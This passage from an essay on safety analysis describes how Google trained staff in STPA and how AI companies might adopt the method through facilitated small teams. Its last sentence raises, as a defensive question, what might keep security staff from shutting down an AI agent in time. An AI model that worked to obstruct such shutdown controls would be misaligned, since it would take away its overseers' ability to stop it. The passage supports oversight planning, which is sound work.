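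Google's experience suggests that adoption would also take more than a decision by management. Holthaus recounts in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that the first class, in 2021, had 40 people. Staff found examples such as the Mars lander interesting but didn't see how they applied to software, so the trainers switched to cases from Google. They then held a two-day workshop on control structures, where the hardest thing to teach was how much detail to include. Each of the seven participants brought a different system, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each one to give useful advice.

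A later three-day workshop covered all the steps of STPA. It filled up within days, but only about half of those registered came. Most attendees liked it but didn't try the method on their own systems. In response, Google developed short recordings with homework, so that staff begin analysing their own system as they learn.

This makes Mylius's estimate of a few weeks' training look optimistic for most AI companies, although he was describing people who already work in system safety. Thomas recommends a probably more realistic arrangement, in which an experienced facilitator guides a small team that does most of the work and consults specialists who needn't know the method. In one project, specialists took less than 15 minutes to suggest causes for a scenario. An AI company could similarly ask its security staff, in a single meeting, what might stop them from shutting down an agent in time.
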